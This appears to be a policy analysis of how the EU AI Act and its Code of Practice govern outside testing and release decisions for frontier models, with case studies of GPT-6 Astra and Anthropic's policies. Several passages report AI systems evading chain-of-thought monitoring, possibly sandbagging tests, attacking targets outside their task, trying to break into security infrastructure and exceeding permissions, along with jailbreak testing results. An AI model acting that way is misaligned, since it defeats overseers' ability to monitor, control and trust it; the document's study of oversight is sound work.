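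The AI Office could also set a minimum standard for the test instead of the model. It might, for example, expect a human trial to have at least an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues' trial would have failed this standard, and a provider could have found that out in advance with a pilot study. Such standards would be easier to agree on than a limit on how dangerous a model can be, because they don't involve deciding how much risk is acceptable. They would not work for every method, though, and nobody has proposed a convincing equivalent for open-ended red-teaming, where evaluators don't know in advance what they are looking for.

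A third view emphasises public justification. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that many testing decisions that look technical involve values. Her main example is OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This overestimates the model's abilities if it would have failed, but counting refusals as failures could miss a dangerous ability. Martino Lena considers the choice defensible, but the documentation does not distinguish it from a purely technical one.

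She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life when providers make such choices, and that providers explain what they decided at each one. The AI Office would not prescribe the decisions, but it could compare them across companies and question the unusual ones. She thinks fixed safety standards are too optimistic a goal while the technology changes this quickly.

The proposal would have been useful for METR's evaluation, where the treatment of cheating mattered most and METR disclosed it voluntarily. The Code already requires signatories to justify many of their choices, but mostly to the AI Office and in a form that each company designs. Publication would let other researchers object, and they are often the first to notice a flaw in a method. Some details would have to stay secret, particularly in biology. A company can also publicly and clearly explain a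 test that is too weak, so publication helps only if an expert reads the explanation and the company has to respond.

Article 55 refers to protocols and tools, so its wording best fits the procedural view. But it also states their purpose, which is to identify and mitigate systemic risks, and the Code defines an "appropriate" measure as one that is suitable and necessary for its purpose. On that basis, a provider would have a weak defence if it followed every step but used tests that could not have detected the risk it was looking for. The AI Office would have a stronger basis for asking how large an effect a test could have detected than for asking whether the provider had completed the steps.

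## Testing by independent outsiders

A provider that evaluates its own model chooses the tasks, the scoring rules and the amount of effort, and it has a commercial interest in a reassuring result. Independent evaluators are the obvious check on this. Appendix 3.5 of the voluntary Code of Practice requires companies with very capable models to have external experts test them. The AI Act itself is less strict, although Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November 2026 that such testing is an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*.

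### What the Act says

Article 55(1)(a) requires adversarial testing but does not specify who should do it. Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate (quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*). Annex XI also treats internal and external testing as alternatives in its list of what providers must document. The references to internal testing suggest that the legislators did not intend to require outside testing of every systemic-risk model.

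Virkkunen's statement is easier to defend when applied to signatories of the Code's safety chapter, because they have promised outside evaluation. A signatory that skips it without a valid exemption would have to convince the AI Office by other means, as a non-signatory would.

The best legal argument for her view is that Article 55 requires protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. If experts come to regard outside testing as part of any sound evaluation, a provider without it may not meet that standard. But insiders and outsiders can follow the same protocol, and the recital would count against this reading in court. The Commission is likely to press companies on outside testing anyway, since it asked them how they had used external experts in its first requests for information in August 2026.

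### From the first draft to the final text

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, would have committed signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". It suggested the AI Office and suitable third parties as testers, and said the testing might include a review of the provider's own evidence. The passage contained no exemptions but didn't specify how much testing was sufficient. The Decoder questioned whether the AI Office had the expertise. It also pointed out that the Commission could make the requirement legally binding by approving the Code. The Digital Omnibus has since removed that option.

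The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, made it harder than the second for providers to exempt themselves from outside testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, welcomed this change but considered the Code's safeguards as a whole much weaker than in the first draft. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that some industry bodies called the external risk assessments burdensome.

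Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, called mandatory outside assessment arguably the most contentious measure in the process. They wanted it to be the default, exempting only providers that couldn't find a qualified assessor in a four-week search. The final text of July 2025 is quite close to this. Its example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days, or four weeks. But it also exempts models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which Soder and Oueslati's proposal would not have allowed.

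The name of this exemption changed late in the process. METR's template for the third draft has a section on "safely derived models", while its template for the final Code refers to "similarly safe or safer models". A derived model presumably had to come from the earlier model, for example through fine-tuning. Under the final text, a model trained from scratch can also qualify.

The final text is much more specific than the first draft about who may test and what the company must give them, so the AI Office can check compliance more easily. But Appendix 3.5 requires only model evaluations, whereas Soder and Oueslati understood outside assessment to include a review of the provider's risk management as well. An outsider hired by Aldine, the invented company, might discover that its model is better at hacking than Aldine thought, but nobody outside the company would have to check whether Aldine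 had underestimated the damage from an attack on hospitals. The final text also no longer suggests the AI Office as a tester.

### Who may test, and on what terms

Samwald and colleagues define an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider or its associated companies. The provider must not control the evaluator's conclusions either, and contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should ensure this.

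Evaluators must also have significant expertise in the risk concerned, experience of evaluating models and adequate information security. If they need access to confidential business information, they must agree to protect it. The Code doesn't require a licence or accreditation, so the provider initially decides who is qualified and explains its choice in the Model Report.

Appendix 3.5 applies to each systemic risk separately. Aldine therefore needs qualified outsiders for all four mandatory risks and any others on its list, though one organisation could cover several. Because the evaluations are part of the full risk assessment, they must take place before launch.

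Outside evaluators are entitled to the same kind of access, information, time and other resources as the company's own team, subject to background checks if they could reach the weights of an unreleased model. The company may not store or analyse their inputs and outputs without their express permission. Otherwise it could learn the test questions and train a later model to do well on them.

Outside evaluators' freedom to publish is less protected before a model's launch than after it. Once a model is on the market, the company must not retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules of conduct, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Appendix 3.5 contains no such guarantee for those who test before release. Under the Code, these evaluators should keep control over publishing their findings, but only within existing confidentiality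 obligations, which the company usually drafts. It would have been better to apply the same time limit to both groups, with an exception for dangerous details.

### Claiming that a new model is similarly safe

Suppose Aldine wants to launch a second model on 1 June 2028. The new model is its first model with extra training in programming, and it can operate a computer unsupervised for a whole day, up from an hour. The safeguards are the same. Aldine claims that it doesn't need outside evaluators because the new model is similarly safe for all four mandatory risks. It relies on the following benchmark scores, where a higher score means a more dangerous model.

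| Risk | Benchmark | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 400 written laboratory questions | 71% | 69% |
| Cyber offence | 500 hacking tasks | 60% | 63% |
| Loss of control | 300 tasks on evading monitoring | 8% | 8% |
| Harmful manipulation | 300 attempts to persuade test subjects | 34% | 33% |

Aldine is right that the three-point increase in cyber offence is not statistically significant. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +9 points. But the Code allows only a negligible margin of error and expects a wide safety margin for measurement error, so an interval that includes a nine-point increase counts against Aldine. Aldine would need about 18,000 tasks to narrow the interval to one point either side, or somewhat fewer if it compared the models task by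 task.

More tasks wouldn't make the claim valid, because it also fails the conditions on new scenarios and on known differences between the models. The first model could help criminals break into a hospital network, while the second might carry out most of the attack by itself overnight. The second model's ability to work alone also undermines the claim for loss of control, despite the identical scores, since a model that works alone for a day has more opportunities to copy itself unnoticed. It could also run many fake social media accounts, so the claim is doubtful for manipulation too.

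The claim is strongest for chemical and biological weapons, the only one of the four risks that the exemption could cover. The score is slightly lower, and an attacker would still need practical laboratory skills that the model can't supply. But Aldine would have to rule out that the model could now operate biological design software for an inexperienced user.

Aldine would need outsiders for the other three. A public call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, ignoring public holidays, so Aldine would have to open the call by 6 April. Opening it on that date would leave no time to negotiate contracts or check security.

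The exemption suits a cheaper or smaller model better than a true successor, because companies normally release successors to offer new abilities. It does have two weaknesses:

- The reference model can be any model that was on the market before the Code's publication, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. It need not have gone through the Code's full process, so a company could compare its new model with one that no outsider has ever tested.
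- The Code lets companies disregard minor increases in capability and doesn't clearly stop them from using one exempt model as the reference for the next. Ten releases that each scored one point higher than the last could add up to a substantial increase without an outside test. The AI Office could prevent this by insisting on a comparison with the last model that outsiders tested.

### When no evaluator is available

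A provider is also exempt if it fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying the candidates it has identified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. For Aldine, this could mean a wider safety margin and, in a borderline case, stronger safeguards or no launch. Its Model Report must also justify the exemption.

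The Code doesn't specify what happens if no evaluator accepts because of the company's terms. Aldine could offer a good evaluator five days of access on the condition that it never publishes its findings, and then report that its search had failed. This would probably conflict with the duty to provide adequate time and access. Under the Code, signatories should also interpret every measure in light of its purpose, so the AI Office could reject such a search. But it would have to ask for the correspondence, because the company's account of the search might not include the terms.

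### Outside testing in practice

A November 2025 indicator from the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies against the Code's requirements. It drew on company documents and a survey, so the companies themselves supplied much of the information.

| Provider and model | Outside testers | Longest access before release | Deepest access | Publication by testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Apollo Research | Not given | Early versions of the model | After company review |
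| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine organisations, including AISI, METR and Apollo Research | 2 to 3 weeks | Version without safety training or filters | With approval for pre-release tests; freely for later tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | 3 to 5 weeks | Model with safety filters off | Not given; Google staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not named | Over 5 weeks | Version without safety training or filters | After company review |
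| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Not given | Version without safety training or filters | Freely after release |

The indicator lists no outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Some of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out before the Act's duties for models began in August 2025, so the table shows both what companies did voluntarily and how they responded to the new rules.

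The longest access OpenAI gave outside testers was shorter than the Code's example of 20 business days. AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before Anthropic launched the model. A week may be enough to repeat an existing test on a new version, but it is hardly enough to design and debug a new test.

None of the companies reported giving outsiders access to a model's activations or weights. This access would help outsiders check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

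Outside testers covered the risks unevenly. The indicator lists both of Anthropic's under misalignment, the tendency of a model to pursue aims its developers did not intend. Misalignment corresponds to loss of control, so the other three mandatory risks had no named outside tester. OpenAI's nine testers together covered biology, hacking and loss of control, but one of them was Microsoft, which is not very independent because it has a large stake in OpenAI.

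Google DeepMind let outsiders choose their own methods, but its own experts rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. This is probably the clearest departure from the later Code, which requires evaluators to reach their conclusions free from the provider's control. OpenAI had the final say on which of its testers' findings appeared in its system card, the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. METR was able to publish its full GPT-5 report separately.

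In 2026, the largest developers still used outside testers before release, but chose them case by case. METR had extensive access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for its June evaluation and still published unflattering results. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra around the start of September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

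Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it to approved partners on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Similar American organisations got access. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute which depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth". The Next Web cautions that this may have been a single decision rather than a new policy.

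The Code would not have prevented the decision. It requires qualified outside evaluators but doesn't entitle any particular institute to test a model, so Anthropic could comply by using the American organisations if they met the criteria. This freedom is useful when a company needs a specialist, but it also allows a company to avoid the evaluators most likely to cause trouble.

### Why companies find it difficult

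A rough calculation suggests that the workload for outside evaluators is manageable, although the most common practical objection is that there are too few of them. Suppose ten providers each launch two systemic-risk models a year and need outsiders to evaluate four risks per model. That makes 80 evaluations of about 20 business days each. A team working 220 days a year could do eleven, so eight teams would be enough. Fifty models a year would require about 19 teams.

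Companies often launch competing models within weeks of each other, and an expert on pathogens can't easily replace one on hacking. Soder and Oueslati argue that a firm requirement would encourage new organisations to enter the market, because they could count on demand. This is plausible only if the AI Office rejects weak claims for an exemption. Soder and Oueslati also want the AI Office to accredit evaluators, and the EU and its member states to support the market with grants and competitions.

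Payment is a harder problem. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers, and the Code doesn't forbid this. It does forbid financial dependence, but it doesn't specify how much of an evaluator's income may come from one company. A fee that makes up 3% of an organisation's budget is probably harmless, but at 60% the organisation has a strong reason to avoid upsetting the client.

Soder and Oueslati cite the scandals at Enron and Wirecard as evidence that companies can't be trusted to check themselves. But both companies paid outside auditors, who failed to stop the fraud. The examples support the stricter conclusion that someone other than the tested company should choose or pay the evaluator. Public funding would achieve this, as would a fund that all providers pay into.

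Companies also worry about secrecy and theft. An evaluator with deep access may learn how a model works before competitors do, and a version without safeguards would be dangerous if stolen. These concerns justify security checks and some redaction, but a company can also cite them to suppress an embarrassing result. The Code partly addresses this by letting evaluators tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they received. The AI Office can then compare their account with the company's, even if the public sees neither.

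### Evaluators inside the company

Even a well-run outside test covers only a few weeks of a model's development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving third-party evaluators permanent access to verify companies' safety measures (Fladgate, *AI Round-Up*, 2026). He committed Anthropic to the idea. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

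Evaluators who work inside a company could observe much that Appendix 3.5 does not cover. They could follow a model through training, see how staff use it before launch and notice tests that the company leaves out of its report. Long before anyone claimed that Aldine's new model was similarly safe, evaluators inside the company would know that it could work unsupervised for a day.

The evaluators could also become too close to the people they are supposed to check, especially if the company selects and pays them. Martino Lena points out that additional experts would still judge models against standards set by the providers. She also notes that Anthropic made its commitment only days after the decision on Mythos 5.1, and argues that safety should not depend on companies happening to make the right choice. Both pledges are voluntary, so their value will depend on details such as whether the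 evaluators can publish without permission and whether the company can dismiss them.

Fladgate reports that Elon Musk suggested competing companies test one another's models before release. A competitor would have the necessary skills and might pass the Code's test of financial independence. But it would also benefit from finding faults and learning secrets, so the conflict-of-interest rules would probably exclude it in most cases.

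Hungary wants to make outside supervision compulsory. In October 2026, it proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts in an informal discussion paper, as 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) reports. The team could join a company's work during development and testing, assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the development of a dangerous model. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* adds that the evaluators would have to pass vetting and security clearance in advance. The paper also proposed national contact points for cases where a provider loses control of a model.

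Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, defended the plan at a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels on 1 December. He agreed with much of what Amodei had proposed but said voluntary commitments by companies were not enough. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that other ministers also supported more international cooperation, though Germany's minister stressed that Europe had to catch up in developing advanced models. Finland and Estonia have made a more modest request for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models.

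The Commission's position is less clear. In September, it joined the leaders of 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In October, however, Virkkunen told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but this is much weaker than having a permanent team that can halt a training run.

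Hungary's plan would therefore almost certainly need new legislation. It would also be hard to carry out, because most of the companies concerned develop their models in the United States, where an EU team could not enter their offices without permission. The EU could make access a condition of selling in Europe, but some companies might then release their most capable models there later or not at all.

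## Deciding whether a tested model may be released

Even after a good evaluation, a company must decide whether to release its model, because a score does not show whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Under Commitment 4 of the Code of Practice, signatories must set limits in advance, compare their findings with them and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. No authority has to approve the release first. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the Commission can use its own powers to evaluate a model only once it is on the market. The US government reviewed Astra before OpenAI launched it, but that review was voluntary and expressly not an approval.

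### Risk tiers and the safety margin

A risk tier is a level of capability or risk for which a company sets safeguards in advance. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must define measurable tiers for each of the four mandatory risks. They must base the tiers on what a model can do, though they may also include its tendencies or estimates of harm. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached, so a company must add a higher tier once its model reaches the top one.

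Aldine, the invented company, might define four tiers for cyber offence:

| Tier | What the model can do | Safeguards before release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain known attacks | Usage policy and monitoring |
| 2 | Carry out single steps of an attack under human direction | Refusal training and filters |
| 3 | Complete an attack on a simulated hospital network alone in at least 20% of attempts | As tier 2, with advanced functions for vetted users only |
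| 4 | Do the same against a network with expert defenders | No release until Aldine has developed stronger safeguards |

Aldine can still release a model that reaches a tier, but only after it puts that tier's safeguards in place and then finds that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

Suppose the model completes the attack in 12 of 100 attempts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to just under 20%, so a margin for sampling error alone would barely keep the model out of tier 3. But the margin must also allow for weak elicitation, later gains in capability and circumvented safeguards. If users raised the success rate of Aldine's earlier models by half by giving them better tools, the same increase would bring the estimate to 18% and the upper end of the interval to about 30%. Aldine should then treat the model as tier 3. The Code does not prescribe the size of the margin,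 so a less cautious company could put the same model in tier 2.

If a risk is unacceptable, or can be expected to become so soon, the company must act before it proceeds. It must withhold the model, restrict its use, or withdraw or recall it if it is already on the market, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule covers development and internal use as well as release, so a bad result can require a pause months before launch.

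### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI has signed the whole Code. Its Preparedness Framework, a company policy that dates from December 2023, has two levels equivalent to risk tiers, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

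On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and introduced monitoring wherever the model acted as an agent, including in training. This is roughly how a safety margin should work, since OpenAI treated uncertainty about the level as a reason to take precautions. OpenAI had published its definition of the level before it tested Astra, so outsiders could compare the announcement with that definition, but they could not check whether all the work in question had stopped.

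OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. The main evidence, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), came from long tests in which the company's experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI sensibly withheld the products' names because the flaws may not have been fixed yet, but this prevents independent researchers from repeating the tests.

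The results from Irregular, an outside security laboratory, were less clear. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, but a company that wanted to avoid the Critical level could have used these results to argue that its model fell short. The Code requires measurable tiers, but words such as "many" and "hardened" leave much room for interpretation.

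Its framework does not match the Code's list of mandatory risks very well:

| Mandatory risk under the Code | Nearest category in OpenAI's framework | Astra's level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological and chemical | High |
| Cyber offence | Cybersecurity | Critical |
| Loss of control | AI self-improvement, in part | Below High |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None |

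OpenAI also ran many tests of whether Astra stays within its instructions. These tests are relevant to loss of control, but they do not set tiers for it. To comply with the Code, OpenAI would need tiers for loss of control and manipulation, and a further tier for cyber offence because Astra has already reached the highest existing one. It may have set these tiers in the Framework it gives the AI Office, which the public does not see in full.

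### OpenAI's decision that the safeguards were sufficient

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The company's Safety Advisory Group used an internal report on the safeguards when making its recommendation, as did OpenAI's leadership when making the final decision. OpenAI published only a summary of that report, leaving out details that could help attackers. A favourable decision under OpenAI's own framework does not by itself satisfy the Code, which requires the company to justify to the AI Office why each systemic risk is acceptable, including risks that fall short of what OpenAI considers severe harm.

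The main safeguard was to limit access, which the Code lists as an example of a suitable mitigation. A small group of testers would get the strongest cyber functions first, followed by security professionals in a programme called Daybreak Blue. The system card reports a test in which Astra had to write programs showing that security flaws could be exploited. It completed 2.4% of the tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

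Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve requests got past the model's training, leaving separate filters to stop them. OpenAI's automated searches found further jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added countermeasures. Four private organisations also tried to get around the safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

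A more difficult issue was that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The company acknowledged in the system card that it probably could not reliably detect the model secretly underperforming in tests. The British institute AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it avoid monitoring. AISI did not test whether the model uses them for this, and its time was limited.

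This finding weakens the case for release because it casts doubt both on low scores in tests of dangerous abilities and on chain-of-thought monitoring, which was one of the safeguards. The Code's safety margin has to cover both problems. OpenAI replied that Astra was better behaved than its predecessor, that monitoring was only a second layer of protection, and that it had seen evasion mostly when it asked the model to evade. Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better than those that read only its reasoning.

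Martino Lena uses the decision as an example of a judgement that better science alone would not settle. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's good behaviour, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. If the company means this, its Model Report should list such a loss among the conditions under which the justification for the release would fail.

The evidence of good behaviour also has limits. OpenAI built a test based on a July incident in which its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to clarify how this test related to Astra's training and to add that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

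AISI later found a less favourable result in another setting, The Next Web reported on 28 September. In simulations with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, a pre-release version of Astra carried out unrequested attacks on targets outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both results may be correct, because the tests were different, but a provider that relied only on the first result would need a wide margin.

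The release on 3 September came 19 working days after the announcement of 7 August. The Code gives 20 working days as an example of adequate time for a single evaluation. Some testing probably began before the announcement, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI rushed, but the AI Office could reasonably ask which tests were run on the final safeguards and how long they lasted.

### When Astra reached the EU

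Ruberry (2026) reported on 3 September, in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, that OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra in stages, starting with organisations in its Daybreak security programme. Business and Pro subscribers began to get access a day later (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). The model became generally available on Amazon's cloud service on 8 September (AWS, 2026, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*).

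The best evidence of an EU release is OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), last updated on 2 September. It names OpenAI Ireland Ltd, established in the EU, as the provider. Article 53 requires such a summary only for models on the EU market, so OpenAI evidently planned to supply Astra there from the start. OpenAI probably first supplied the model in the EU on 3 September or within the next few days, though the summary does not prove that any European customer had access on 3 September itself.

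The Model Report is due when the model reaches the EU market. If that was 3 September, the full report was due by 24 September at the latest, even with the AI Office's consent to a delay. OpenAI could not postpone the deadline by supplying only a few organisations first, because even a limited first supply counts as placing the model on the market. OpenAI stated in the summary that Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, so the later deadline for older models does not apply.

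### GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

By contrast, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had reportedly not stayed reliably within what it was permitted to do.

Withholding a model is the first measure the Code lists for unacceptable risk, so a signatory should do this if its safeguards can't make up for such behaviour. But outsiders had little more than a press report on GPT-6.1, whereas for Astra they could read a long system card and compare it with results from Irregular and AISI. The AI Office may not know much more about GPT-6.1, because a provider must submit a Model Report only when it places a model on the market. Commitment 4 still applies if OpenAI continues to develop the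 model or use it internally, where its tendency to exceed its permissions would matter.

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. In the model's system card (2026), Anthropic found that the model had reached the company's CB-1 threshold, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns help with novel ones. Anthropic could therefore release the model with the safeguards it requires for CB-1.

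OpenAI draws a similar line in biology. Its High level covers helping novices with known threats, and its Critical level includes helping experts develop a novel one. Astra and Opus 5.5 are therefore both above the lower limit and below the upper one. Each company chooses its own tests and decides which scores count as reaching a level, so comparing the two classifications doesn't show whether the models are equally dangerous or which is closer to helping with a novel weapon.

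### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It committed instead to publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports.

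Anthropic has also signed the whole Code, and Commitment 4 allows a signatory to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, whatever its rivals are doing. If Anthropic has a model without adequate safeguards and a competitor is close behind, the policy would let Anthropic continue, but the Code would require it to stop or reduce the risk first.

One way Anthropic could try to avoid the conflict is to keep the policy as a general statement and follow stricter rules in the Framework that it submits to the AI Office. This would be legal, but Anthropic would find it hard to apply two sets of rules to one model's development, because it trains the model long before supplying it in the EU.

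A signatory could also define acceptable risk by comparison with other companies' models, on the grounds that one more model adds little harm if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. The Code requires providers to consider what competing models can do. But if every company reasoned this way, the total risk could keep rising while each release looked harmless. The signatory must also justify how its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable, and being no riskier than competing models doesn't ensure this if those models are dangerous.

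The AI Office wants companies to use clauses about competitors only in exceptional circumstances. A clause that applied whenever Anthropic lacked a significant lead would be hard to reconcile with this, since the leading companies are often close together.

The conflict so far concerns what the new policy allows Anthropic to do, since the policy does not require it to continue with a dangerous model. The release of Opus 5.5 is not an example of the conflict, because Anthropic did not use competition to justify it. If Anthropic ever used that justification, it could withdraw from the voluntary Code, but Article 55 would still require it to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

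### Who sets the limits

The most common criticism of Commitment 4 is that providers set the limits by which the AI Office judges them. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it uses to enforce the rules. The Code requires providers to justify their acceptance criteria but leaves them considerable discretion over what counts as an adequate justification.

Astra's biological tests show how much depends on these choices. In a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's limit of 80%, but 90% once the company counted refusals as successes. For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of biological design, three of them new:

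| What the model had to predict | OpenAI's limit | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change a protein's activity | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well certain coronaviruses enter cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra did not reach any of the four limits, so OpenAI did not treat it as Critical in biology. But the company called the limits preliminary. It based those for the three new tests partly on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that they were difficult to set. If OpenAI had subtracted a 15% safety margin from the first limit, the threshold would have been 0.51, and Astra would have exceeded it. One such result wouldn't show that the model can help design a new pathogen, but it would have weakened the conclusion that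 Astra was not Critical.

Letting companies set their own limits is practical because they know their own models best, and because a number written into the Code in 2025 might already refer to a test that every new model passes. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests for the High level for this reason. A company also can't quietly move its written limits after a bad result, because under the Code it must record how and why it changed its Framework and give the AI Office the new version.

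The usual reply to this criticism is that the AI Office can challenge the limits. A signatory's tiers must be appropriate for assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and a limit too high for any model to reach would not meet that standard. The AI Office receives the unredacted Framework, can demand further information and, if necessary, use the Commission's powers to order changes or restrict a model. In Astra's case, it could ask why the first limit was 0.600 and whether the decision would have been the same at 0.51.

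This reply is convincing in law but weak on timing, because the Model Report may arrive on launch day, when customers are already using the model and the company has a strong interest in defending its decision. The AI Office would do better to challenge the limits when it receives the Framework or an update to it. The company may not yet know its model's scores then, in which case neither side can argue for a limit just to get the result it wants.

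## Meta and xAI: complying without signing the whole Code

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole Code of Practice, so the AI Office can check their release decisions against the commitments they made. Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that it would not sign, according to *AI Act* (2025) by the French law firm UGGC Avocats. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Safety and Security chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Articles 53 and 55 bind Meta and xAI just as they bind OpenAI, but the two companies have to prove their compliance differently.

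### Who has signed

In early September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories. They include the American companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The other 13 are AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

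The number of signatories has fallen to 21 from about 26 when the European Commission announced the first signatures, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. Accexible, for example, was on the Commission's list in April 2026 but was no longer on it by September. All the large companies that Kroet named are still listed. Most of the 21 have probably never trained a systemic-risk model, and the safety chapter doesn't apply to them until they do.

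The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed the Code, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They still have to comply with the Act if they supply models in the EU, and the Commission's August 2026 requests for information also went to Chinese companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

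### Reasons for refusing and for signing

In July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said Meta would not sign the Code, mainly because it created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. He also expected it to hold back the development and release of advanced models in Europe. xAI's objection was narrower. It said it supported the safety chapter, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and the copyright rules went too far. The safety chapter is by far the most demanding of the three, so the burden of testing was evidently not xAI's reason for rejecting the rest of the Code.

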